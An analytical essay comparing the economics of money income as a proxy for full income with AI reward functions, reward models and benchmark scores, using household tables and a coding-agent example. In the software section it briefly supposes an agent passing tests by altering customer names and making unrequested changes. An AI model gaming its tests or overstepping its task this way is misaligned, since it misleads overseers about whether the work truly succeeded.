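# Money income as a proxy for full income, and what it suggests about AI objectives that leave out what cannot be observed

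## Barr's argument about money income, and the AI measures it is compared with

Money income is the money a person or household receives over a period, usually a year, from sources such as wages, interest, rent from tenants, pensions and cash benefits. Governments tax it and use it to decide who qualifies for help and to count the poor. Economists treat it as a proxy for full income. A proxy is a quantity that people measure and use in place of one they do not measure. Full income is a person's whole ability to consume, including the part that never arrives as money, such as free time, home-cooked meals and the pleasure of a job one likes.

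In *Economics of the welfare state*, the British economist Nicholas Barr (2004) argues that money income is an unreliable proxy for full income because nobody can observe what it leaves out, and the size of the missing part relative to money income varies from person to person in no regular way. AI developers also rely on proxies. They train a system to raise a score and judge the finished system by test scores, and both kinds of score leave out things the developers want. Barr was writing about people's incomes and did not make the comparison with AI.

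### From Haig and Simons to full income

Tax specialists took their standard definition of income from two American economists. Robert Haig wrote in 1921 that income is "the money value of the net accretion to one's economic power" between two points in time. In 1938 Henry Simons of the University of Chicago turned this into a sum: the market value of what a person consumes during the period, plus the change in the value of what the person owns. Shaviro (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition*, describes how this formula became, for several decades, the benchmark for nearly every argument about American tax policy. In short form:

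income = consumption + change in net worth

Someone who consumes 25,000 worth of goods in a year and whose savings grow by 5,000 has an income of 30,000. So does someone who consumes the same amount and owns shares that rise in value by 5,000, even if they sell none of the shares and receive no cash from them. Someone who consumes 35,000 by drawing their savings down by 5,000 also has an income of 30,000. In each case, income is the amount the person could have consumed without ending the year poorer than they started it.

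Consumption in this sense includes more than purchases. A family that lives in its own house consumes housing without paying rent, and Brooks (2018), in *The Definitions of Income*, points out that Simons called leisure "a major item of consumption". Full income therefore includes non-money income. Stack, in *Poverty, Inequality and the Welfare State*, a set of lecture slides for economics students, defines full income as money income plus non-money income, or F = M + N, and adds that in practice people measure only M. Lawyers and economists have disagreed since the 1890s about which items belong in N, but Barr's argument depends only on N being large for some people.

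### Barr's three steps

Barr's argument takes up a few lines of a chapter on definition and measurement in the sixth edition of his textbook, *The economics of the welfare state* (2020).

1. Nobody can observe full income.
2. Money income as a proportion of full income "varies widely and unsystematically".
3. So money income is an "unreliable yardstick" for what a person is able to consume.

Barr puts this in terms of a person's opportunity set, all the combinations of goods, services and free time the person could choose. Two people on the same salary have different opportunity sets if one works thirty hours a week for it and the other works sixty. An economist who cannot observe full income cannot describe the whole set, and has to use money income instead.

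The claim is that nobody could observe full income even with better surveys. Simons retold an example from the German writer Friedrich Kleinwächter, in which two officers draw the same nominal pay. One serves with his troops, while the other is aide-de-camp to a prince and gets rooms in the palace, food at the royal table, servants, horses and evenings at the opera. An accountant could put a market price on these benefits, but if the aide-de-camp detests opera and hunting, that price overstates what they are worth to him by an amount no outsider can check. Simons, whom Shaviro quotes at length, called the problem "clearly hopeless" and said that measuring incomes by how pleasant people find their activities "would be the negation of measurement".

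Free time is hardly easier to value. One method values an hour at home at the wage the person could have earned in it. Another uses the wage of someone hired to do the housework. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) gives reasons why the true value need not lie between these two figures. A wage is only part of what people get from a job. Someone who gives up an hour of work they enjoy to be at home must value the hour at home at more than the wage, while someone who finds the job draining may value it at less. Reid (1951), in *Distribution of Nonmoney Income*, had reached a similar view from the statistics of her day. She expected that "a single meaningful estimate" of how all non-money income is distributed would probably never be feasible.

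### Why the varying share does the damage

None of this would matter much for comparing people if non-money income rose and fell with money income. Three invented households illustrate this, with amounts in thousands a year.

| Household | Money income (M) | Non-money income (N) | Full income (F) | Money's share (M/F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Brown | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
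| Clark | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |

Perhaps the Browns own their house outright and work short weeks, while the Clarks earn more but have little free time. The Clarks rank first by money income, with the Adamses and the Browns tied behind them. The Browns rank first by full income, followed by the Clarks and then the Adamses. An official who sees only money income therefore ranks the best-off household equal to the worst-off one.

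If the three money incomes stayed the same but money made up 75% of full income in every household, full income would be 40 for the Adamses, 40 for the Browns and about 53 for the Clarks, and the two rankings would agree. The official would still get every level wrong, because each household's full income would be a third higher than its money income. But the ratio between any two households would be right, and so would any measure that depends only on ratios.

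Money's share of full income does not have to be constant for money income to rank households correctly. If s is that share, then F = M/s. A household with more money than another also has more full income as long as the ratio of their shares is smaller than the ratio of their money incomes. The Clarks have 1.33 times the Browns' money, but their share is 1.6 times the Browns' share (80% against 50%), so the Browns have more full income. The ratio of shares between the Clarks and the Adamses is only 1.07, and ranking them by money gives the correct order.

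This suggests that money income is safest to use when comparing households whose money incomes are far apart. Even if a household with 200 in money had no other income, a household with 20 would have to get more than nine tenths of its full income in non-money forms to overtake it, which must be rare. Between households with 30 and 31, a small difference in free time is enough to reverse the ranking.

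Simons knew that his measure left things out in practice. He defended this by assuming, contrary to Barr, that the missing items "vary with considerable regularity" along the income scale, so that leaving them out would not change anyone's relative position. Brooks grants that this may be broadly true between income classes but doubts it within them. A prison guard and a public-interest lawyer may earn similar wages but get very different satisfaction from their work, and two people with the same wages may work very different hours. The arithmetic of the three households supports Brooks's doubt, because people within one income class have similar money incomes.

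Barr's word "unsystematically" can also be challenged because people trade free time for money in the labour market. As *The Interdependence of Time and Money* observes in a discussion of poverty thresholds, this means that many families with more of one have less of the other, which is a systematic relationship. "Unsystematically" therefore has to mean that the variation can't be predicted from some stated quantity, and it matters a good deal which quantity that is.

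### What depends on the ranking

The case for an income tax has usually rested on the beliefs that people should pay according to their ability to pay and that income is the best measure of that ability. Under a flat tax of 20% on money income, the Adamses and the Browns each pay 6 and the Clarks pay 8. These payments are 15% of full income for the Adamses, 16% for the Clarks, and 10% for the Browns, who are the best off of the three.

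The same problem arises with benefits. If a government pays a cash benefit to every household with a money income below 35, the Adamses and the Browns receive it and the Clarks do not, although the Clarks have a lower full income than the Browns. A poverty count with the same cut-off also includes the Browns.

Official poverty lines are often relative. Stack gives the British one as a household income below 60% of the median, the income of the household in the middle. A relative line works well if money income is the same share of every household's full income, because full income and the line would then both be higher by the same factor. It does not correct for shares that differ between households. Criticism of money measures predates Barr's textbook. Moon and Smolensky (1976), in *Income, Economic Status, and Policy Toward the Aged*, argued that strict money definitions had unduly constrained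 people's ideas of poverty and of economic well-being generally.

Measures designed for one purpose also get used for others. Brooks compared a dozen income concepts that US government agencies use for purposes ranging from economic analysis to distributing transfers. The concepts varied a surprising amount, but he found a common core in adjusted gross income, a figure from the tax return. Several of the other definitions modify that figure, and some surveys refer people to their tax returns. A choice Congress made to keep the tax workable can therefore change who looks needy to an agency that has nothing to do with tax.

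Economists still use income. In *Public Economics*, a lecture for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, Hood defends it as "arguably the best measure of living standards we've got", while adding that consumption is conceptually a better indicator. Barr's position is similar. In his account, economists have to use money income because they have nothing better, so the practical issue is how far to trust it.

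### Rewards, reward models and evaluations

AI developers face that issue when they train a system and again when they test it.

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers of chatbots and coding agents usually begin by adjusting the parameters until the model predicts text well. This gives the model broad knowledge and skill, but does not yet make it a good assistant. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

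The number is the reward, the score that training pushes an AI system to raise. If the reward leaves out something developers want, that thing has no direct influence on how the parameters change. It may improve along with the reward, stay the same, or get worse.

For some tasks a program can compute the reward. A coding agent might get 1 if its change to a piece of software passes a set of automatic tests, and 0 if it fails. No program can check in this way whether a piece of advice is sound or a summary is fair, and asking a person to rate every attempt would take far too long. Developers then collect a limited number of human judgements, often by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer, and they train a second model to predict those judgements. This second model is a reward model. In a common version it gives every answer a number r, and the predicted probability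 that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal and about 88% if A leads by 2. Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and then use r as the reward for the main model. The reward model is a proxy for what a rater would prefer, and the rater's preference is itself a proxy for whether the answer is good, which the rater may not be able to tell.

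An evaluation is a test whose score people use to judge a system, whether or not anyone trained the system on it. It can consist of exam questions with known answers, programming tasks, or attempts to talk the system into doing something harmful. Developers use evaluations to choose between versions of a model, and customers use them to choose between products. The same automatic tests can serve as a reward in one project, where developers use the results to train a system, and as an evaluation in another, where people use the results to judge one.

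### Money income and the score

Suppose a company builds a coding agent and scores it by the proportion of tasks on which its changes pass the automatic tests. The company wants changes that work, but it also wants code that other programmers can read, no new security holes, and an agent that reports accurately what it did and changes only what it was asked to change. Together, these goals are the company's full objective, which corresponds to full income. The test score corresponds to money income. Readability, security and the other goals that the tests don't measure are the omitted component, which corresponds to non-money income.

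The steps of Barr's argument then have counterparts for AI agents. The company cannot directly measure the full objective. Two agents with the same score may differ widely in the omitted component. If they do, and the difference cannot be inferred from the score, the score is an unreliable guide to which agent is better. Two agents that each pass 80% of the tests could be like the Adamses and the Browns, with equal scores but different performance on the full objective. An agent that passes 85% could be like the Clarks, with a higher score than either but worse performance on the full objective than the better of the two.

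The comparison is inexact in places. Pounds or dollars can measure both parts of a household's income, at least in principle, so money's share of the total is meaningful. Passing tests and readable code have no common unit, so for an AI system F = M + N is a way of keeping track of what is missing, not a sum anyone can calculate. The point about rankings doesn't need a unit, since it requires only that the company could say which of two agents it would prefer if it knew everything about both.

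The obstacle to observation also differs. Much of what a test score leaves out can be observed, though it takes a lot of effort. An experienced programmer can read a sample of the agent's code, while no inspector can examine the aide-de-camp's evenings at the opera in a comparable way.

How people use the score probably matters more than either difference. Someone may only read it, as a statistician reads incomes to count the poor. A developer may select by it, producing ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. Or a developer may train on it, which changes the behaviour the score is supposed to measure, much as a tax on earnings can change how people divide their time between paid work and home. Barr's three steps concern a measure that somebody reads. Which of the steps carry over to each of these three uses of an AI score?

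## Listing what the measure leaves out

Whether someone reads a score, selects by it or trains on it, the work starts with a list of what the score leaves out. It helps to write a reason beside each entry, because the reason limits what anyone can do about the omission. Five reasons cover most entries:

- the item has no price, so there is no agreed way to add it to the rest;
- someone could observe it, but not cheaply enough to do so in every case;
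- nobody can observe it yet at the time of scoring;
- nobody thought of it when they designed the measure;
- people disagree about whether it counts.

Plenty of items are missing for two or three of these reasons at once.

### Income, item by item

Leisure is the clearest example of something with no market price. Statisticians know roughly how much of it people have. Since 2003, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has run a large survey of how Americans spend their days, which Nordhaus (2009) uses in *Measuring Real Income with Leisure and Household Production*. But economists have no agreed method for valuing an hour of leisure, as Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) point out in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*.

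Home production covers cooking, cleaning, childcare and similar unpaid work. Nordhaus separates it from leisure by asking whether someone else could do it. A person can pay someone to wash the dishes, but not to play their round of golf for them. Housework therefore has a comparable market price, but governments have still left it out of national income. The US Department of Commerce published its original report on national income in 1934, under the guidance of the economist Simon Kuznets. The department acknowledged that the services of housewives must be very large in total, but omitted them because they belonged to family life rather than business and because there was "no reliable basis" for estimating their value.

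Enjoyment of work is harder to account for. Clarke and Kopczuk mention a student who chooses an academic career because it looks like fun, although a law firm would pay far more. If the firm offered 180,000 a year and the university pays 90,000, the academic life is presumably worth at least an extra 90,000 a year to that person. An economist can work this out only by knowing about the rejected offer, and tax returns don't list the jobs people turned down. Many people would also say that the enjoyment shouldn't count, at least for tax.

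The housing that owners get from their own homes can be roughly priced. If similar houses in the street rent for 12,000 a year, an owner who lives in one receives about 12,000 worth of housing a year before upkeep. Valuing every house costs money. The US government counts the rental value of owned homes as income in its national accounts but ignores it in its tax law.

Public services such as free schooling and health care have a known cost, but that cost is a poor guide to what each household gets. If medical treatment counted as income at cost, a person would count as richer after being treated for a heart attack. Roads and national defence are even harder to include, because there is no obvious way to divide them among households.

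Some income cannot yet be observed when the year ends. A rise in the value of a family firm is income under the Haig-Simons definition, but no market quotes a price for the firm's shares, and US tax law generally doesn't tax the gain until somebody sells. Other items are missing because nobody had thought of them when the measure was designed, such as free video calls in a household survey designed in 1938. A time diary would also not record changes in how pleasant an hour is. Nordhaus points out that technology can make the same hour more pleasant, as anaesthetics did for surgery and air conditioning did for factory work.

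Omissions can make a measure too high as well as too low, so N, the omitted component, can be negative. Clarke and Kopczuk compare two business owners who each take in $100,000 a year, one with expenses of $90,000 and the other with expenses of $10,000. A tax on receipts treats them alike. Governments have levied such taxes anyway, presumably because receipts are easier to measure than profits. A salary has uncounted costs too, such as a long commute.

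### The price of an hour

The American economist Gary Becker gave full income its usual formula in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). He defined it as the money a household could earn if it devoted all its time and other resources to earning. For a single person with T usable hours, an hourly wage of w and an income of V from property, this is

F = wT + V

Someone who works h of those hours has a money income of M = wh + V. The rest of their full income is N = w(T − h), the pay they give up by not working the remaining hours.

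Suppose two workers each have 100 usable hours a week and no property. One earns 20 an hour and works 40 hours, for a money income of 800 and a full income of 2,000. The other earns 40 an hour and works 20 hours, for the same money income but a full income of 4,000. If the lower-paid worker cut back to 20 hours, their money income would fall to 400 but their full income would stay at 2,000. Becker's full income is close to Barr's opportunity set in that it depends on what people could have, not on how they divide their time.

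The formula also values the better-paid person's free evening at twice the other's. That is a reasonable measure of what each gives up by staying at home, but hard to accept as a measure of how much good the evening does them.

Nordhaus, who takes over Becker's concept under the name "whole income", turns the point that a wage is only part of what people get from a job into a formula. Someone who can choose their hours will keep working until one more hour of leisure is worth as much to them as one more hour of work, so

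value of an hour of leisure = wage + value of the hour's work in itself

If someone earns 20 an hour and would need 5 an hour to make up for the unpleasantness of the job, their leisure is worth 15 an hour. Nobody has measured the compensation people would need for unpleasantness. Most studies avoid the problem by assuming that work is equally agreeable at home and in a job, which lets them value an hour of housework at the wage after tax. The calculation also assumes that people choose their hours, which isn't true of the unemployed, and a pensioner may have no wage to start from.

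The price put on an hour of time matters a good deal, because most unpaid activities consist almost entirely of time. Nordhaus costs a family's laundry at $21, with $20 for an hour of someone's time and $1 for soap and the use of the machine. At $10 an hour, the same laundry would cost $11. He concludes that attempts to measure whole income are "doomed to fail for lack of critical data".

He did find that one question doesn't need the price of time, namely how fast full income grows. Under his assumptions, the growth rate is a weighted average:

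growth of full income = (market share of work time × productivity growth in the market) + (home share of work time × productivity growth at home)

Americans spent about 3.5 hours a day on paid work and 3.8 on unpaid work between 2003 and 2006, so the weights are roughly 48% and 52%. The price of time drops out because people who have balanced their hours value the last hour equally in every use, so moving an hour from one use to another leaves them no better or worse off. Nordhaus has to assume that people balance their hours, that paid and unpaid work are equally agreeable and equally productive, and that time does not become more pleasant. He also needs the growth of productivity at home, on which he found virtually no serious research. The result is still useful because it means that an omission that ruins a measure for one question can do much less harm for another.

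### Where to stop adding

Clarke and Kopczuk arrange definitions of American income from narrow to broad, starting with what appears on individual tax returns, which fell from about 70% of national income in the late 1970s to about 60% some forty years later. National income also includes employer health insurance, the rental value of owned homes and the profits that companies keep. Adding government transfers and gains on assets people have sold gives what they call a narrow version of the Haig-Simons definition. A broad version adds household production, which by one official estimate would have raised gross domestic product by more than 25% in 2020. They then add leisure, valued at a version of the federal minimum wage, and suggest that one could go on to sleep, happiness and health, though they mean the last steps to be "provocative more than precise".

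How income is defined affects who looks rich. Estimates of the top 1%'s share of US income in recent years range from under 9% to almost 25%, depending on the measure. Some of that gap comes from choices other than what to include as income, such as whether to deduct taxes and whether to count households or individuals.

Haig conceded that an ideal analysis might treat income as "a flow of satisfactions", but he wanted something more definite and chose money values. Simons agreed, and in a passage that Clarke and Kopczuk quote, he wrote that income has to do with "rights which command prices" and not with sensations. He had a reason to leave happiness out, since a tax official needs a figure that the taxpayer can dispute and a court can check. If the tax on free opera tickets depended on how much people enjoyed opera, they could lower their tax by claiming to dislike it.

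This gives up some accuracy in return for a rule that different officials can apply in the same way. Simons knew that the rule still required judgement. Paint is a business cost for a professional artist but consumption for a hobbyist. He thought there was "something quite arbitrary" about where consumption ends.

### A change to a piece of software

Automated tests appeal to developers for much the same reason, since two people who run the same tests on the same code should normally get the same result.

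Suppose a company's monthly report crashes for customers with names like O'Brien. The program puts each name between single quotation marks inside a database command, and the apostrophe ends the name too early. The company asks a coding agent to fix this and adds an O'Brien to the tests. The agent writes a line that doubles every apostrophe, and the database reads each pair as one apostrophe. The report now works and every test passes.

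The new line may still be insecure. Some databases also give the backslash a special meaning, and an attacker who can choose a customer name might use one to insert a command. An expert has to search for such an attack, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the code is safe. Assessing readability also takes an expert's time. The next programmer to read the line that doubles apostrophes may have to work out why it is there.

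The score also leaves out how well the code fits the rest of the project, but for a different reason. Suppose the project already has a function that sends names to the database safely, and other parts of the program use it. The new code then adds a second way of doing the same job. A programmer who knows the project would notice the duplicate at once, so the main difficulty is deciding how much it should count against the code compared with a failed test. Nobody at the company has ever set that weight, which is the AI score's counterpart to a missing price.

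Some effects appear only months later, long after the tests have run. For example, the company might move to another database that treats apostrophes differently, and the report would break again.

The agent could also have made the tests pass by removing the apostrophe from every customer's stored name, but letters to the O'Briens would then be addressed to OBrien. No test checked for this because nobody imagined that a request to fix a report would lead to changes in the customer records.

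Finally, suppose the agent notices the same fault on the invoice page and repairs that too. One manager would be pleased, and another would object to a change that nobody requested.

| Reason for the omission | In money income | In the test score |
|---|---|---|
| No price or weight | An hour of leisure | A second way of doing the same job |
| Costly to observe | The rental value of each owned home | A security hole, or code that is hard to read |
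| Not observable at the time | The rise in value of an unsold family firm | A fault that appears after a change of database |
| Nobody foresaw it | Free video calls, for a survey designed in 1938 | Changes to customers' stored names |
| People disagree whether it counts | The pleasure of an enjoyable job | An unrequested repair to the invoice page |

### Gaps that nobody foresaw

A developer who has thought of the stored names can add a test for them, but nobody can list in advance the items that no one has thought of. Employment contracts have the same problem. A contract can't say what the worker should do in every circumstance because the parties can't foresee them all, describing even the ones they can foresee would take too long, and a court couldn't verify some of them afterwards. Economists call such a contract incomplete.

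Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), argue that a reward is incomplete in the same way. They discuss a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot loses no reward by knocking it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase. The contract is as incomplete as the reward, but the worker fills the gap using law, custom and a general sense of what an employer would object to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI researchers to study how people supply these implied terms, and to build systems that can do the same.

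OpenAI has since put a version of this idea into its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI wrote that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version rests on five values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the other four. An instruction is therefore strong evidence of what a person values, but it doesn't capture everything they value.

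The document warns against two opposite mistakes in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. One is to follow instructions only literally, which fails in cases that users "did not fully anticipate". The other is to decide privately what someone really wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind. The coding agent would presumably do best to ask before touching the customer records.

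The Spec also contains a general principle about controlling side effects and telling the user about them, which covers unlisted cases such as the vase. Mowshowitz regrets that the October version changed this principle from a rule that users cannot override to one that they can. His main criticism is of the Spec's new examples. In many of them, several considerations support the same answer, which does little to show a model what to do when considerations conflict.

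OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Asking a model to infer the missing terms also gives the developer a new thing to measure, how well the model infers them, and any test of that will leave things out too.

### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected in September 2026 to AI companies treating major open problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve such problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

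Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because, according to the declaration, it was a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these until they were fit for a textbook, and some became tools for the whole population decades or centuries later. A count of solved problems omits that later work, what students learn by trying, and proper credit to the people whose earlier ideas a solution uses. Most of these take years to appear, so no one could include them in a score on the day a solution is announced.

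In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the British mathematician Gowers (2026) gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no two positive whole-number cubes, or higher powers, can add up to another of the same power. He began with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and these in turn by 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always ends in a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He got nowhere with the theorem, so those hours would add nothing to a count of solved problems, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later met them in class.

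A similar omission occurs in software. A programmer who repairs the O'Brien fault learns how the report works, but if an agent repairs it, perhaps nobody does. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the declaration, also extends the declaration's argument to software development.

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because he doubts that mathematicians share a single goal. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others value problems because they lead to understanding. For the problem-solvers, a solved problem is part of the full objective rather than a proxy for it.

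Other mathematicians replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but called understanding "not canonical but relative", since mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, said that universities were counting papers and citations long before AI became good at producing results. Doğan's point seems right, so mathematicians can't treat the proxy as something AI companies imposed on them.

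### Whether there is a full objective at all

These disagreements raise a serious doubt about comparing the two lists. A household has some real ability to consume, whether or not anyone measures it. It is much less clear that there is a fact about how much a company wants readable code compared with passing tests. The manager, the security team and the customers would give different answers, and most of them have never considered the question. OpenAI does not want to settle such matters for society as a whole. Its *our approach to the model spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey, according to the company's own view of the social good, would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If there is no full objective, a critic who says that a score omits part of it may only be stating their own preference.

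Full income depends on judgments about what to include, such as whether health care counts and whether the food and sleep that keep a worker going are consumption or a cost of earning. Clarke and Kopczuk conclude that no measure could be comprehensive without controversial choices of this kind. Better data would not remove the need for them. Nordhaus's index of full income has a unique value if people would keep dividing their spending and time in the same proportions as they grew richer. Otherwise, its value depends on the path that consumption and prices took.

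The price put on free time can reverse the ranking of two households. Suppose one has 40,000 a year in money and 1,000 hours of free time, and the other has 30,000 and 2,000 hours. At 7 an hour, the first has the higher full income, by 47,000 to 44,000. At 15 an hour, the second does, by 60,000 to 55,000, so there is no fact about which household is ahead unless there is a right price for an hour.

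Some comparisons come out the same whatever price we put on free time. A household with an income of 45,000 and 2,100 hours of free time is better off than both, as long as free time has any value. Similarly, almost everyone at the company would prefer the repair without the security hole to an otherwise identical repair with it, and would prefer that people named O'Brien kept the apostrophe in their names. An inventory is enough to make these judgements before anyone has agreed on weights, but not to decide whether a secure, clumsy repair is better than a neat one with a small risk.

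So the objection is weaker than it first appears, because it applies to both sides of the comparison, though one difference remains. An economist cannot make an hour of leisure worth 10 to a household by declaring it so, because its value depends on the household's preferences. A company, however, can decide that it will accept no duplicate functions, or that any security hole outweighs any number of passed tests, and that decision becomes part of what it wants from the agent.

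## Finding out how the left-out part varies with the measured part

A list of what a measure omits doesn't show how badly the omissions distort it. Even a large omission leaves the ranking of households unchanged if it is the same size for all of them, while a smaller one that differs between households can reverse the ranking. So we next need to find out how much the omitted component N varies, and whether it tends to rise or fall with money income M. We assume for now that people only read the measure and that no household changes its behaviour because of it.

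### The correlation between money income and full income

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 if they fit a rising line exactly, −1 if they fit a falling line exactly, and 0 if they have no linear trend.

The correlation of M with full income F depends on how much M varies, how much N varies, and how far they vary together. The variance of M is the average squared distance of households from the mean of M, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance. The covariance of M and N is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if households with more money also tend to have more non-money income. Since F = M + N,

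Cov(M, F) = Var(M) + Cov(M, N)

Var(F) = Var(M) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(M, N)

and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

corr(M, F) = [Var(M) + Cov(M, N)] / √{Var(M) × [Var(M) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(M, N)]}

If M and N have equal variances, this simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between M and N.

| Correlation of M with N | Correlation of M with F | Pairs of households that M ranks correctly |
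|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.87 | 5 in 6 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 3 in 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 2 in 3 |

The last column assumes normally distributed incomes and randomly chosen pairs. Tossing a coin would rank half of the pairs correctly, so a correlation of 0.71 is less impressive than it sounds.

The variances of M and N need not be equal. If M and N are uncorrelated, the correlation of M with F is 0.89 when the standard deviation of N is half that of M, and 0.45 when it is twice that of M. Suppose the correlation is 0.89 across all households, and an official looks only at households with similar money incomes, where the standard deviation of M is a quarter of what it was. N varies as much as before, so its standard deviation is now twice that of M, and the correlation drops to 0.45. Brooks's doubt about comparisons within an income class therefore holds even if money income is a good proxy across the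 whole population.

### Three meanings of "unsystematically"

Eight invented households show how much Barr's argument depends on whether it is M or F that fails to predict the variation in N. N is unrelated to M in the first four households and to F in the other four.

| | Money income (M) | Non-money income (N) | Full income (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N unrelated to M | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| | 20 | 30 | 50 |
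| | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| N unrelated to F | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| | 50 | 10 | 60 |

In the first group, households with 20 in money average 40 in full income, and households with 40 average 60, so an extra unit of money predicts one extra unit of full income. In the second group, full income is 40 for the household with 10 in money, averages 50 for those with 30, and is 60 for the household with 50, so an extra unit of money predicts only half a unit of full income.

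In general, the slope of the straight line that best predicts F from M is

slope = Cov(M, F) / Var(M) = 1 + Cov(M, N) / Var(M)

If N is unrelated to M, the covariance is zero and the slope is 1. An economist could then estimate a household's full income by adding the average of N to its money income. The estimate would often be wrong, but it would not tend to be too high or too low at any particular level of money income.

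If N is unrelated to F, it helps to write M = F − N. Money income is then full income with some noise in it, and the slope becomes

slope = Var(F) / [Var(F) + Var(N)]

which is one half if F and N have equal variances. With normal distributions, this line gives the average of F at every level of M. The slope is below 1 because people with a lot of money include some who are well off altogether and some who take little of their full income in other forms. Differences in money therefore exaggerate the differences in full income that one should expect. The correlation between M and F is 0.71 in both groups of the table, so a correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

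Money's share of full income, s = M/F, may instead be unrelated to F. Taking logarithms gives the case just described, because log M = log F + log s. Suppose households have full incomes of either 25 or 100, and those at each level are equally likely to receive 20% or 80% of their full income in money. Money incomes are then 5, 20 or 80. Households with the highest money income have 16 times the money income of those with the lowest, but only four times the full income. As before, the difference in full income is half the difference in money income, but here both differences are in logarithms.

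This last meaning fits Barr's words best, because he writes about a proportion rather than an amount. It also fits Becker's formula. For someone without property, money income is wh and full income is wT, so money's share is h/T, the fraction of their usable hours spent at work. If hours of work are unrelated to wages, the share is unrelated to full income. But Barr doesn't say what the share is unrelated to, and it could be money income. In that case, a household with 10% more money income would typically have 10% more full income too.

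How much the choice matters depends on how widely the share varies. Boerma and Karabarbounis (2017), in *Inferring Inequality with Home Production*, used American data from 1995 to 2016 on 32,993 working-age couples. They found that wages and hours of paid work were relatively uncorrelated, and that wages accounted for most of the variation in earnings. In Becker's terms, the share was roughly unrelated to full income and varied much less than full income, so the slope in logarithms should have been nearer to 1 than to one half. The sample excludes households earning under $3 an hour, and therefore those with no earnings, for whom a wage is no guide to full income.

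### Home production

Economic theory gives a reason to expect N to fall as M rises. An hour of cooking costs a highly paid person more in lost wages, so they should cook less and buy more meals. Frazis and Stewart (2009), in *How Does Household Production Affect Measured Income Inequality?*, tested this on American data from 2003. The official time-use survey collects one day's diary from one person in each household, which is a poor guide to how much housework the household normally does. They therefore used the diaries to predict each household's home production from its income, wages, education, ages and children, and added the prediction to the money incomes of 3,329 households. They valued the time at the wage of either a cleaner or a specialist in each task.

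The predicted relationship did not appear. The correlation between money income and home production was close to zero; the paper gives its range as −0.10 to 0.20 in one place and −0.12 to 0.10 in another. In the estimate that used specialist wages and counted time spent minding children during other activities, a household with $1,000 more in money income had about $5 less in home production. The slope of full income on money income was therefore 0.995, almost exactly the slope of 1 expected if home production were unrelated to money income.

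Inequality still fell a lot when Frazis and Stewart counted home production. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households have the same income and 1 if one household has all of it, fell from 0.416 to 0.328 with home production valued at the cleaner's wage. When they replaced each household's home production with the average, the coefficient was 0.325. Nearly all of the fall was therefore due to adding a large constant, which reduces the ratios between incomes without changing how households rank.

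Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly how well money income ranks households once home production is counted. In the specialist-wage version, the standard deviation of predicted home production was about 0.19 times that of money income. The ratio rises to about 0.34 if we treat all the unexplained differences between diaries as permanent differences between households, but this must be too high because people do more housework on some days than on others. With these two ratios, the formula gives correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 between money income and full income. These estimates suggest that money income ranks households well even though it is a poor measure of their full income.

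The result depends on the dollar value assigned to an hour of home production. Frazis and Stewart valued each task at the same hourly rate for every household, reasoning that a lawyer is unlikely to be five times better than a carpenter at building a deck. Dorn and Folbre (2022), in *Income and Time Poverty*, contrast this approach with valuing people's time at the wages they give up, which would make the value of home production rise with earnings even if everyone did the same amount. They also doubt that every hour is worth the same, since a poor household with no paid work available may put in many hours that achieve very little.

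Boerma and Karabarbounis started from much the same fact, that hours of work at home are unrelated to wages and spending, and concluded that home production makes inequality larger. In their model, some households get more out of an hour of childcare or shopping than others. Nobody observes this difference, so they infer that a household is good at such work if it could earn a high wage and still spends many hours on it.

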